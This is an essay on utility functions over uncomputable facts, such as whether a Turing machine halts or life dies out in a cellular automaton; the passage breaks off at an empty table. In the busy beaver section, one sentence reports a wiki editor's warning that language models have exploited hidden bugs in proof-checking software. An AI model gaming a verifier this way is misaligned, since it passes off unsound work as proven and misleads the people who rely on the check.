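# Preferences over uncomputable facts: halting Turing machines, dying cellular automata and the scope of expected utility

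## Computable functions, halting and expected utility

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and recommends the act with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. The two fields meet when an agent cares about a question that no algorithm can answer in every case. A mathematician might want a certain program to run forever, or someone might hope that life never dies out in a cellular automaton, a simulated universe made of cells that change state by a fixed local rule. Such wishes are easy to state, and each either comes true or does not. Whether expected-utility theory can accommodate them depends on what the theory requires of a utility and on what exactly "no algorithm"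 means.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second, where it writes 1, moves right and switches back. Starting from a blank tape, it prints 010101... without end. Other machines reach a halting state and stop, and the symbols then on the tape are their output. The same entry gives a machine that adds two numbers using four working states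 and a halting state.

A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit. This makes negative results strong, because a Turing machine never fails for lack of time or memory. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that some Turing machine can carry out any computation that a step-by-step method can. On that assumption, the terms "algorithm", "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable.

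A machine's table is finite, so we can write it as a finite text and give that text to another machine as input. The halting problem is to find one program that takes the description of any machine and an input, and always reports correctly and in finite time whether the machine ever halts on that input. No such program exists. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof, which runs as follows.

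Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to build a program q that takes the description of a program p as input. First, q runs H to find out whether p would halt if given its own description. If H outputs "halts", q loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", q halts at once. When q is run on its own description, it therefore halts if H outputs that it doesn't, and loops if H outputs that it halts, so H is wrong in both cases. Everything in q apart from H is trivial to build, so H cannot exist.

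Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which many textbooks credit with this theorem, never uses the word "halt", and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of real numbers. He did prove that no algorithm can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the "halting problem". Printing and halting differ only slightly, because a programmer can alter any machine to halt when it prints a chosen symbol, or to print a special symbol just before it halts. Halting can therefore stand in for any event that we could detect when it happened by simulating the process step by step. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

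The theorem is about the whole family of machines. For any one machine, there is a trivial program that prints the right answer, either "halts" or "runs forever", even if nobody knows which program it is. Many cases are also easy. A machine that returns to exactly the same state, tape and head position will repeat forever, and an observer can notice this. A machine with a fixed, finite tape has only finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat, and an algorithm can decide which. Hamkins and Nenu note that the hard cases are machines that run forever without repeating.

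### Confirming a yes, confirming a no

A program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If it halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it halt. If every even number from 4 on is such a sum, as mathematicians conjecture, the program runs forever, and watching it will never establish that. Someone may still prove the conjecture, but no sound and mechanically checkable proof system can prove, for every machine that runs forever, that it does so. If one could, an algorithm could run any given machine while searching for a proof that it runs forever. Either the machine would halt or the search would find a proof, so the algorithm would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

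A question is semidecidable if a search confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". The standard example is whether a Turing machine halts. A question is co-semidecidable if the same holds with "yes" and "no" swapped, as with whether a machine runs forever. Ord's *Hypercomputation* uses the equivalent terms "semi-computable" and "co-semi-computable". A question with both properties is decidable, because an algorithm can run both searches in parallel until one finishes.

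Logicians sort harder questions by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in their statement. They start with a relation that an algorithm can check, such as Ord's example HaltsBy(x, t), which holds if machine x halts within t steps. An algorithm can check this by running x for t steps. The statement that x halts is "there is a time t such that HaltsBy(x, t)", and the statement that x runs forever is "for all times t, not HaltsBy(x, t)". Logicians write Σ for statements that begin with "there is" and Π for those that begin with "for all", with a subscript for the number of alternating blocks.

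| Level | Form | Example | What a finite run can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | There is a time... | The machine halts | A "yes" |
| Π1 | For all times... | The machine never halts | A "no" |
| Σ2 | There is a time such that for all later times... | The machine prints only finitely many digits | Neither |
| Π2 | For all times there is a later time... | The machine prints infinitely many digits | Neither |

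Hamkins and Nenu illustrate the second level with a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, and prints one digit for each pair it finds. It prints infinitely many digits exactly if there are infinitely many twin primes, which is an open question. Running the program for any finite time can't settle the question, because it may find another pair after a long gap, and the latest pair it has found may be the last.

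Suppose an oracle answered every halting question correctly. We could use it to find out, for any given time, whether a program would print another digit after that time. If the program prints only finitely many digits, asking about successive times would eventually produce a "no". If it prints digits forever, every answer would be "yes" and the questioning would never end. So the question of whether a program prints infinitely many digits is strictly harder than the halting problem.

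Deciding whether a program prints infinitely many digits is also as hard as any Π2 question. A Π2 statement has the form "for every n there is a k such that...", where an algorithm can check what follows. For any such statement, we can write a program that looks for a suitable k for n = 0, prints a digit when it finds one, goes on to n = 1, and so on. This program prints infinitely many digits exactly if the statement is true, so a method for deciding whether programs print infinitely many digits would also decide every Π2 statement.

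### Functions of finite descriptions and of endless histories

A function whose inputs have finite descriptions is computable if some program takes any such description, runs for a finite time and prints the function's value. Addition is computable, but the halting function, which is 1 for Turing machines that halt and 0 for the rest, is not. Ord also uses a counting argument to show that almost all functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable. There are uncountably many such functions but only countably many Turing machines to compute them, meaning that one could number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on.

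Utilities are real numbers, which may have endless decimal expansions, so a program cannot always print all their digits. Even printing them one by one can be impossible. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of adding 0.222... to 0.777... when the digits arrive one at a time. As long as both patterns continue, the program cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum, because a later pair of digits might add up to more than nine and push the total past 1, or to less than nine and leave it below 1. Yet four digits of each number are enough to establish that the sum is within a thousandth of 1. Modern computable analysis therefore calls a real-valued function computable if a program can take any input and any desired precision, and print a fraction at least that close to the true value.

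The other complication is that some inputs are infinite. Lopez-Wild notes in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that the classical definition of computability covers only countable sets, whereas economists routinely define utilities on uncountable sets such as the real numbers. A history, meaning a complete record of a universe over all time, raises the same difficulty because it is an infinite string of symbols, and there are uncountably many such strings.

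A function U that assigns a value U(ω) to each history ω is computable if there is a program that, for any ω and any positive fraction ε, reads symbols of ω as needed, halts, and prints a fraction within ε of U(ω). A program that halts has read only finitely many symbols, so every computable U is continuous. For example, suppose each symbol is 1 if the sun shone on that day and 0 if it did not, and sunshine on day n is worth 1/2ⁿ. A program can find the value of a history to within a thousandth by reading the first ten symbols and adding up what they are worth, because the remaining days together add at most 1/1024.

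A function can be uncomputable for different reasons in the two settings. A program can read the whole description of a Turing machine, and the difficulty with halting is working out what that description implies. A function of histories may be uncomputable just because its value depends on the entire string, which a program can never finish reading, even when it can read any individual symbol.

### Expected utility

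In decision theory an outcome is one of the ways things might turn out, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u assigns a real number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery P over outcomes x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ is

E[u] = P(x₁)·u(x₁) + P(x₂)·u(x₂) + ... + P(xₙ)·u(xₙ).

When the outcomes form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. The agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility.

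A traveller is on her way to a wedding. Arriving on time has utility 10, arriving an hour late has utility 6, and missing the wedding has utility 0. A slow train will certainly get her there an hour late, so its expected utility is 6. A fast route with a tight connection gets her there on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise makes her miss the wedding. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should take it. If the chance of making the connection were 0.5, the fast route's expected utility would be only 5 and she should take the slow train. At 0.6 she would be indifferent. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 would lead to the same choices, so the size of the numbers means nothing in itself.

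An agent who has to calculate an expected utility might lack an algorithm for any of three steps. The utility of an outcome might not be computable from its description. The probabilities might be uncomputable even if the utilities are simple. Or the agent might know how much each outcome is worth but have no method for finding out which outcomes would follow from a given act.

### Reductive utility

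The formula says nothing about what an outcome is, or about how anyone would obtain its utility. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes one package of answers, which he calls reductive utility and sets out in order to argue against. It has three tenets:

1. Worlds are basically physical. The possibilities over which a rational agent spreads its beliefs are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
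2. Utility is a function of worlds. It assigns a real number to each complete configuration.
3. That function is computable.

On this view, a world is a full list of answers to basic physical questions, such as where each particle is. The answers are logically independent, and together they determine everything else. Demski allows small exceptions, such as an agent's beliefs about where it is in the universe.

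If utility is a function of worlds, an agent can care about things it will never observe. Also, once all the physical facts are fixed, no uncertainty remains about a world's value. For example, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, the utility function itself has to pick out the beautiful arrangements of quarks.

For the computability tenet, Demski represents a world as an infinite string of bits, each recording whether a basic statement is true, and requires a program that approximates the string's utility to any desired precision. This is the definition given above for histories. He did not recall seeing anyone defend all the tenets together in writing, though he had heard the view in conversation, and he later conceded that he had made it a bit more extreme than necessary.

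The concession matters because the computability requirement can be separated from the rest of the theory. A function from worlds to numbers is a legitimate mathematical object even if no program can evaluate it, and the formula for expected utility does not involve programs. Demski imagines a defender of the requirement asking what we lose by accepting it. Halting machines and dying automata can be used to test the opposite, what expected-utility theory loses if it drops the requirement but keeps worlds and utilities.

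## Caring whether a Turing machine halts

The simplest halting preference comes from the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. You are about to see the source code of a machine that is already running. You gain 2 units of utility if the machine ever halts and nothing if it runs forever. This preference is clear, but no program can evaluate it for every machine you might be shown. The commenter who proposed the case took it as evidence that the computability tenet is too strict.

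The value V(M) of a machine M is 2 if M halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program that could estimate V(M) for every M with a guaranteed error of less than 1 would solve the halting problem, because an estimate above 1 would mean that M halts and an estimate below 1 would mean that it doesn't. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can compute V exactly or approximate it with that guarantee.

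### Listing the machines that halt

A program can still list all the machines worth 2 units. In round n, it runs each of the first n machines for n steps and prints the number of any machine that halts, so every halting machine eventually appears on the list. If the program instead ran each machine to completion before starting the next, it would get stuck on the first one that never halts.

The proposer concluded that we should require utilities to be "enumerable" rather than computable. A critic in the same thread doubted that this word has a useful meaning for real-valued functions. One could call V enumerable if some program, given M, lists all the fractions below V(M). The 2-unit preference meets this definition, since a program can list the fractions below 0 straight away and add those from 0 up to 2 if M halts. But suppose you lose 2 units if M halts, so that V(M) is −2 if M halts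 and 0 if it runs forever. A program that has listed −1 can't remove it if M later halts. The definition therefore oddly admits a reward for halting but excludes a penalty for it.

The critic thought that the proposer's reasoning really supports a weaker requirement, limit computability. Here a program prints a series of guesses that converge to the right value, and nobody need know when they have arrived. For both the reward and the penalty, the program guesses 0 while M runs and switches to 2 or −2 if M halts. It changes its guess at most once. (The proposer had in mind something stronger than this, modelled on logical induction, which a later section takes up.)

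For machines with n states and two tape symbols that start on a blank tape, a guess of 0 becomes safe after a definite number of steps. Only finitely many such machines exist, so among those that halt, one takes the longest. Mathematicians call its number of steps BB(n), and BB is known as the busy beaver function. Any of these machines still running after BB(n) steps will run forever. A program that could compute BB(n), or any number at least as large, for every n could therefore decide halting by waiting that long. No program can decide halting, so the waiting time has no computable bound.

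### One machine has one value

Although no program computes V, some program computes the value of any given machine. That value is either 2 or 0, so one of two trivial programs prints the right answer, as with halting itself. The same is true of any finite collection of machines, because a program can store all the answers in a finite table. Uncomputability arises only when a single program has to handle infinitely many machines.

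In the 2-unit case, this matters when the source code arrives. Before then, you need a rule that assigns a value to every possible machine, and no algorithm supplies one. Afterwards there is one machine and one correct number, but you don't know which number it is.

You may lack that knowledge for a very long time. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. A machine can check every proof from these axioms, shortest first, and halt if it finds one that ends in a contradiction, so it halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, so they would expect this machine to be worth 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever, and it cannot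 prove that the machine halts unless it proves something false. A program that prints the machine's value still needs only one line.

Such machines can be small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked for the smallest n at which ZFC can't determine the value of BB(n), and whether it is closer to 10 or to 1,000,000. They built a 7,910-state machine that ZFC can't prove runs forever, if ZFC is consistent. The machine tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman rather than searching directly for contradictions. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that the argument relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof.

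Others soon built smaller machines. According to the same history of records, Stefan O'Rear got down to 1,919 states and then 748 in the month that the 7,910-state machine appeared. Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023 and Rohan Ridenour 643 in July 2024. The current record machines come from Andrew J. Wade's compiler, which translates a more readable language into Turing-machine tables. Provided that the construction has no bugs, his smallest machine for this purpose has 432 states and two symbols, so its whole table has 864 entries.

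There is also a claimed 254-state machine. A language model generated the design, and someone has recently formalised it, but an editor on BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* urges caution because such models have exploited hidden bugs in proof-checking software before. For now it is safer to treat 432 states as the record.

Most of these machines search for a contradiction in a slightly weaker theory, as an editor explains on BusyBeaverWiki. This theory omits the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which among other things prevents a set from containing itself. Logicians know how to turn any contradiction in the full theory into one in the weaker theory, so searching the weaker theory doesn't change whether the machine halts, and it takes fewer states.

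"Unprovable" here always means unprovable from particular axioms. ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large "subtle cardinals" (a kind of very large infinite set) proves that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that a machine searching ZFC for contradictions runs forever. But this stronger theory can't settle whether some other machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki lists one with 493 states, from February 2026, that extends Wade's machine. Adding axioms settles more machines each time, but no sound proof system with mechanically checkable proofs settles all of them.

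Someone who cares whether one particular machine halts, even one of these, can therefore meet a requirement that utilities be computable. One of the two trivial programs computes her utility, even if she doesn't know which. The requirement only rules out valuing machines in general by whether they halt.

### Where the uncomputability sits

The proposer and the critic went on to disagree about which part of the valuation is uncomputable. The critic split it in two. A function called eval takes a machine to its outcome, and U takes an outcome to a number. The value of a machine is then

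V(M) = U(eval(M)).

The proposer held that U is computable and eval is not. Suppose the possible outcomes are "halts with output 0", "halts with output 1" and so on, plus "does not halt". Giving each label a number is easy, and the only difficulty is finding out which label applies to a given machine. The proposer thought this matches ordinary life, where people are much better at knowing what they want than at knowing how to get it. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can check whether a finished board is a win, but finding a move that keeps a winning position winning is far harder.

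This seemed backwards to the critic. Turing machines only compute, so the step from machine to outcome should be the computable one. On this view, "does not halt" should be the limit of what one sees while the machine runs, rather than a label attached to an outcome.

We can make this exact by writing the outcome as an endless string, with a 0 for each step at which the machine is still running and 1s from the moment it halts. Then eval is computable, because a program can find the nth symbol by running M for n steps. But U has to distinguish 000000... from strings in which the first 1 comes very late, and a program can't do this because it reads only finitely many symbols before it answers.

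| What counts as the outcome | eval, from machine to outcome | U, from outcome to number |
|---|---|---|
| A label such as "halts" or "does not halt" | Uncomputable | Computable |
| An endless record of the run | Computable | Uncomputable |

If eval and U were both computable, a program could chain them to compute V, which is impossible. So at least one of them is uncomputable, and how we describe outcomes determines which. This matters for reductive utility because its third tenet is about U alone. The agent's 2-unit preference is the same under either description, but it meets the tenet if a world comes with a label stating whether the machine halts, and violates it if a world is a complete physical record, as in the first tenet.

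### Rice's theorem for values

The critic accepted that something has to be uncomputable here, citing a generalization of Rice's theorem. The original theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program computes. The generalization covers functions with real-number values:

*Suppose f gives a real number to every Turing machine, and gives the same number to any two machines that compute the same function. If f is computable, then f is constant.*

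Two machines compute the same function if, for every input, including the blank tape, either both halt with the same output or neither halts.

To prove the theorem, let L be a machine that never halts on any input, and suppose that some machine N has a different value from L. Choose a fraction t strictly between f(L) and f(N). We can then decide whether a given machine M halts on a blank tape, as follows.

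1. Build a new machine M′. Given an input x, M′ first simulates M on a blank tape and ignores the result. If the simulation finishes, M′ then runs N on x.
2. If M halts, M′ always gets past the simulation and computes the same function as N, so f(M′) = f(N). If M runs forever, M′ never halts on anything, so f(M′) = f(L).
3. Compute f(M′) precisely enough to see which side of t it is on. A precision finer than the distance from t to the nearer of f(L) and f(N) will do.

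The answer reveals whether M halts. No program can decide this for every M, so no such N exists. Every machine therefore has the same value as L, and f is constant. The proof works without a method for finding N or t because, if they existed, the deciding program could contain them, just as one of the two trivial programs contains the right value for a single machine.

The theorem applies to a wide range of preferences. An agent might value machines that print a proof of some conjecture, compute prime numbers, or give the right answer to one particular question. If she cares only about the machines' results and isn't indifferent between all machines, no program computes her valuation.

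She can escape the theorem by caring about how a machine works as well as what it computes. *Rice's theorem* notes that we can easily decide whether a machine halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Two machines can compute the same function while only one of them halts that quickly, so the theorem doesn't apply. Her halting preference also becomes computable if halting after t steps is worth 2/2ᵗ units and running forever is worth nothing. Once a machine has run for ten steps without halting, its value is at most 2/2¹¹, or 1/1024, so a program that needs to be within a hundredth can print 0 and stop. The original preference is uncomputable because halting is worth the full 2 units however late it happens.

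The critic still asked why anyone would want to assign utilities to Turing machines. The proposer replied by imagining an agent outside a universe, whose every action causes that universe to run a particular machine. Choosing a machine is then like acting in the world to shift it towards some outcomes rather than others. If that is right, valuing machines is no stranger than valuing acts by their consequences, and the mathematics only requires that the consequences include facts about an unlimited future. A later section examines the separate question of whether anyone could hold such a preference.

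### Shrinking the outcomes to two

Another commenter on Demski's post thought that the difficulty comes from a bad choice of model. Demski's own example was an agent who cares only whether it ever presses a certain button. If that is all the agent cares about, the commenter argued, there need be only two outcomes, "pressed" and "not pressed", and a utility over two outcomes is trivially computable. For the halting preference, the outcomes would be "halts" and "does not halt", with utilities 2 and 0. The expected utility of running M is then

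2 × P(M halts) + 0 × P(M does not halt) = 2 × P(M halts).

The commenter based this on the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes. An act determines which outcome follows from each state, so one can group together all the states that lead to the same outcome. The commenter acknowledged that this moves all the complexity out of the utilities and into the probabilities, P.

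Demski replied that two outcomes are too few even to describe what the agent perceives. The agent observes whether the button has been pressed today, not whether it is ever pressed, and has good reason to organise its picture of the world around what it can observe. The commenter answered that the set of outcomes need not be the agent's whole picture of the world, only the part that utility depends on. Demski responded that this gives up the position under attack, in which utility is a function of the same complete worlds that are assigned probabilities.

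Demski also gave a version of the example that is harder to reduce to two outcomes. Each day is a string of bits. One computable function reads off whether the agent pressed the button that day, and another gives the day a small reward, discounted so that all the rewards together never matter more than the button. Demski asked how the commenter would redescribe the outcomes in this case. A halting version would give you 2 units if the machine halts, plus 1/2ⁿ for each step n at which the head scans a 1. These extras total at most 1, so they never outweigh halting, but they create infinitely many possible values, so two outcomes are not enough.

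One could still describe each outcome as a pair, with one bit for whether the machine halts and an endless record of what the head scans. A program can compute the utility of such a pair to any precision, so the commenter's strategy still works for the harder example, but it loses the simplicity that made it appealing. The halting bit is the same label as before, and no program can compute it from the machine. A suitable choice of outcomes can always make U computable here, but it can't do the same for V, and an agent choosing between machines needs V or at least a probability to use in its place.

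### Finite, countable and uncountable sets of states

*Does the Utility Function Halt?*, an online discussion started by a user called OrphanWilde, concerns a hypothetical program that takes the state of a universe and returns a number for how desirable it is. OrphanWilde asks whether we could give this utility program the state of a computer that is running another program. If a universe where that other program halts is better than one where the computer wastes energy on an endless loop, the utility program seems to need an answer to the halting problem.

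According to one reply, the answer depends on how many states are possible. If there are finitely many, a table listing the value of each can serve as the program. This covers OrphanWilde's computer if we assume its memory is fixed and finite, since such a machine must either halt or repeat itself.

According to a correction in the thread, even the finite case has an exception, because the probabilities in an agent's preferences may themselves be uncomputable. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the best has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of the middle one is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Let p be the decimal whose nth digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could approximate p to any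 desired precision would solve the halting problem by revealing every digit, so no such program exists, even though the table of utilities has only three rows. The uncomputability comes from the infinite precision of p rather than the number of states, and rounding p to a few decimal places removes it with almost no loss to the agent.

For the case of countably many states, each with a finite description, the reply gives a counterexample. Each possible universe has a number, and the universe is worth $1 if that number describes a Turing machine that halts and $0 if it describes one that runs forever. This is the 2-unit preference with values in dollars. Rounding doesn't help, because every value is already a whole number of dollars.

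The reply says only that utilities "might not be remotely computable" if there are uncountably many states, as with endless histories, or if some states have no finite description.

Someone else in the thread argued that every utility function must be computable, because we could discover it by placing the agent in various universes and watching what happens. But finding a value by experiment is different from computing it. As another participant pointed out, the answers to the halting problem might be encoded in the digits of the fine-structure constant, which physicists measure. Increasingly precise measurements would then yield answers that no algorithm could produce.

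### Fixed machines, chosen machines and machines that contain the agent

In the 2-unit case the machine is already running and you can only watch. If the 2 units add to whatever else you care about, every act includes the same V(M), which cancels when you compare acts. You can choose well without knowing whether M halts, or even having an opinion about it. Your opinion matters only if you face something like a bet on M, where the payoffs of your acts depend on whether M halts.

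Suppose instead that the agent chooses which machine to run. If she can write any program she likes, she writes one that halts at once and collects her 2 units. The best choice is obvious even though her utility is uncomputable. The choice becomes difficult when someone else decides which machines are available. If she knows that at least one of them halts, she can still run them all in parallel and pick the first to finish. If she doesn't know this, she may wait forever.

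No algorithm, however clever, would always give her an answer and choose correctly from every pair of machines, even though it would never have to put a number on either machine. Suppose a program C, given any two machines, always names one of them, and names the one that halts whenever exactly one does. We can build a pair on which C fails. The two machines share the same text apart from a label, 1 or 2, and each can reconstruct the full text of both. (A standard theorem of Kleene's guarantees that programs can obtain their own text.) Each machine runs C on the pair. The one that C names then loops forever and the other halts, so C has named the wrong one.

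The agent may also be part of the machine. Suppose a machine W simulates a room with an agent in it, and halts if the agent presses a stop switch. If she wants W to halt, she can press the switch. But suppose she first tries to find out whether W halts by running a copy of it and waiting for the result. The copy contains a copy of her, who runs a further copy and waits, and so on. Because she and all her copies are waiting for a result, none of them ever presses the switch, and W runs forever.

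A better method of prediction wouldn't always help her. If she presses the switch exactly when her predictor reports that W will run forever, the predictor is wrong whatever it reports, by the same argument that proves the halting problem unsolvable. Participants in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* recognised OrphanWilde's puzzle as partly this problem of an agent that has to model itself. One suggested that a utility program on real hardware would be imperfect and only approximate its own effect on the world. The same person considered having the program evaluate the world as if the program were not running, but thought this would probably defeat the purpose, since we want to know the value of worlds in which the program exists.

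## Caring whether life dies out in a cellular automaton

An agent with an extinction preference cares whether everything alive in a universe will one day be gone. If the universe is a cellular automaton, this question is often the halting problem in another form. Its difficulty depends on how we define life and its end, and some versions are harder than the halting problem.

### The rules of Life

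A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that all change together in discrete steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its neighbours. The grid can have one, two or more dimensions, and it may be infinite.

The best-known example is the Game of Life, or Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its cells form an infinite square grid. Each is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, a live cell stays live if two or three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead (Salo and Törmä, 2022, *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*).

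A single live cell or a pair therefore vanishes at once. Gardner (1970) pointed out in *The Game of Life, Part I* that three live cells do too, unless one of them touches both of the others. Three in a row make a "blinker", which flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A two-by-two block never changes. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Conway chose the rule after much experimentation. According to the website *Conway's Game of Life*, he wanted some simple patterns to change for a long time before dying out or settling down, and no easy proof that any pattern grows forever.

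If a universe starts with finitely many live cells, it has finitely many at every later step, because life spreads by at most one cell per step. A program can therefore simulate it exactly. An empty grid stays empty, since a birth needs three live neighbours, so the program can halt and report extinction as soon as no live cells remain. This makes extinction semidecidable and survival co-semidecidable.

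A pattern can take a long time to die out and still have a predictable fate. *Conway's Game of Life*, a different site with the same name, shows a seven-cell pattern that vanishes after 130 steps, probably the longest that a dying pattern of seven cells or fewer can last. With eight cells there is no limit, because a glider can start as far as we like from the blinker it will hit. But we can predict when they will collide from the starting pattern, by dividing the distance between them by the glider's speed.

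Extinction is also decidable if the grid is finite, for the same reason that halting is decidable on a finite tape. *Conway's game Life perturbed* (2025) studies grids of up to 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join up. A 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so simulating that many steps always settles whether life dies out. The paper also models patterns that are repeatedly disturbed. On these grids, it found no state or set of states that lasts forever apart from the empty one, so life eventually dies out with probability 1.

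### Turning a halting problem into an extinction problem

On an infinite grid, no algorithm decides extinction for every automaton and starting pattern. To prove this, we can design an automaton in which life dies out exactly if a given Turing machine halts. Its cells form a line. Each cell is dead, burning, or a square of the machine's tape. A tape cell holds a symbol and, if the machine's head is there, the machine's internal state as well. The rule has four parts:

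1. A tape cell without the head stays as it is, unless the head moves into it or a neighbour is burning.
2. The cell with the head takes whatever symbol the machine's table prescribes, and the head moves left or right. If the cell on that side is dead, it becomes a blank tape cell with the head on it.
3. If the machine would now enter its halting state, the cell that the head has reached starts burning instead.
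4. A burning cell is dead at the next step, and any tape cell beside it starts burning. Dead cells do not catch fire.

The universe starts with one live cell, a blank square with the head on it. If the machine runs forever, some cell always has the head on it, so life never dies out. If the machine halts after t steps, it has used an unbroken row of at most t + 1 cells. The fire spreads along the row in both directions, and the universe is empty by step 2t + 1.

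An algorithm that decided extinction for all these universes would therefore decide halting, which is impossible. A single rule is enough for this argument, because some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other machine from a description on the tape. If we build a universal machine into the rule, only the starting pattern has to vary. The reduction also works in the other direction, since a program can simulate a universe from a finite starting pattern and halt if the universe becomes empty. An oracle for halting would therefore decide extinction.

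A program can compute the automaton's history, as it can the endless record of a machine's run, so only the utility function is uncomputable. Its value for any single starting pattern is still computable, as it is for any single machine.

### Computers that erase themselves in Life

Plus reports that Conway designed Life while looking for a "spectacularly simple" system that could carry out any computation. An earlier automaton by John von Neumann needed 29 states per cell. In Life, a stream of gliders can carry information, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and collisions between streams can act as logic gates. According to a 2001 introduction from Stanford University, a computer built this way would be practical only for the simplest calculations. But by 2017 a group of hobbyists had built a Life pattern that runs Tetris, according to the wiki TV Tropes.

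Salo and Törmä explain that Life is also "intrinsically universal", meaning it can simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton, using a large block of Life cells for each simulated cell. This includes the automaton with the fire, if we lay its line of cells out on a plane.

But such a simulation doesn't by itself make extinction undecidable in Life. The block of Life cells that represents a dead cell may contain many live ones, so the simulated universe can be empty while the Life grid is not. A computer made of glider streams also leaves its parts behind when it halts. For the proof to apply to Life, a computer that halts has to erase all its live cells, including those that do the erasing.

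Conway's proof that Life supports universal computation and is undecidable appeared in *Winning Ways*, by Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy (1982). The version usually credited to him includes a computer that destroys itself completely when its computation ends, as the proof requires. More recently, Adam Goucher built a block that simulates a cell of another automaton and, according to TV Tropes, "dies" by cleanly destroying itself. TV Tropes is weak evidence for a technical claim, but if the block does leave nothing behind, it would provide a second way to make halting lead to extinction.

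### Simple rules and unknown fates

Undecidability may not require such elaborate engineering. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram follows four small starting patterns in a one-dimensional automaton. Each cell has one of four colours, and its next colour depends only on the total of the colours in its neighbourhood. The first pattern dies out after 36 steps, and the second at step 1,017. The other two have still not died out after ten million steps. They are 31,000 and 39,718 cells wide after a million steps, and 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide after ten million.

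In both cases, running the automaton ten times as long made the pattern about ten times as wide, which suggests that both patterns will keep growing. But these figures don't rule out a collapse at step 20 million, and more simulation could confirm a collapse but could never show that a pattern survives forever. Wolfram suspects that this automaton is "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. If so, no algorithm decides which of its patterns die out. Someone may still prove that these two patterns grow forever.

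Patrick Grim did prove undecidability for an automaton based on game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Grim's *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives each cell of a grid a strategy for playing this game repeatedly against its eight neighbours. After each round of games, a cell adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher than the cell itself.

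Grim first shows how much the outcome depends on the starting arrangement. On a 64-by-64 grid with eight simple strategies placed at random, "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, held every cell by the twenty-second generation. From another arrangement with the same proportion of each strategy, the grid stopped changing after a few generations, and two strategies that mostly defect held most of the cells.

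He then asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every finite arrangement on a fixed infinite background, whether a single strategy will conquer ever more territory. Suitable strategies can act as wires and logic gates, so an arrangement of cells can be a computer. If the algorithm existed, we could build a computer that runs it on the computer's own description. The computer would set off a "strategy bomb", which starts a conquest, exactly when the algorithm predicts no conquest. The prediction would be wrong either way, so, as in the usual proof about halting, no such algorithm exists.

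Grim notes that the same method shows that no algorithm can always tell whether tit for tat will die out. Cells in this automaton change strategy only by copying a neighbour, so a strategy with no players left can never return. If tit for tat starts with finitely many players, a simulation can confirm its extinction, as in Life.

### What counts as life, and what counts as its end

In Life, an empty grid stays empty, so once all live cells die out, they never return. If "life" means organisms rather than live cells, extinction need not be permanent, because the last organism might fall apart into debris from which another later assembles.

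Suppose an agent has a detector, an algorithm that determines whether the universe contains an organism at a given step. She might care whether there is ever a step without organisms, whether they disappear permanently, or whether they keep reappearing forever. She might also count a universe as dead once nothing in it changes. Wolfram Science's *Halting problems* suggests this test as one way to pose a halting problem in an automaton.

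The table gives the logical form of these versions and some others. The starting pattern is finite unless the table says otherwise. If the agent cares about the opposite outcome, Σ and Π change places. (Whether she hopes for extinction or fears it has further consequences, which the next section takes up.)

| What happens | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
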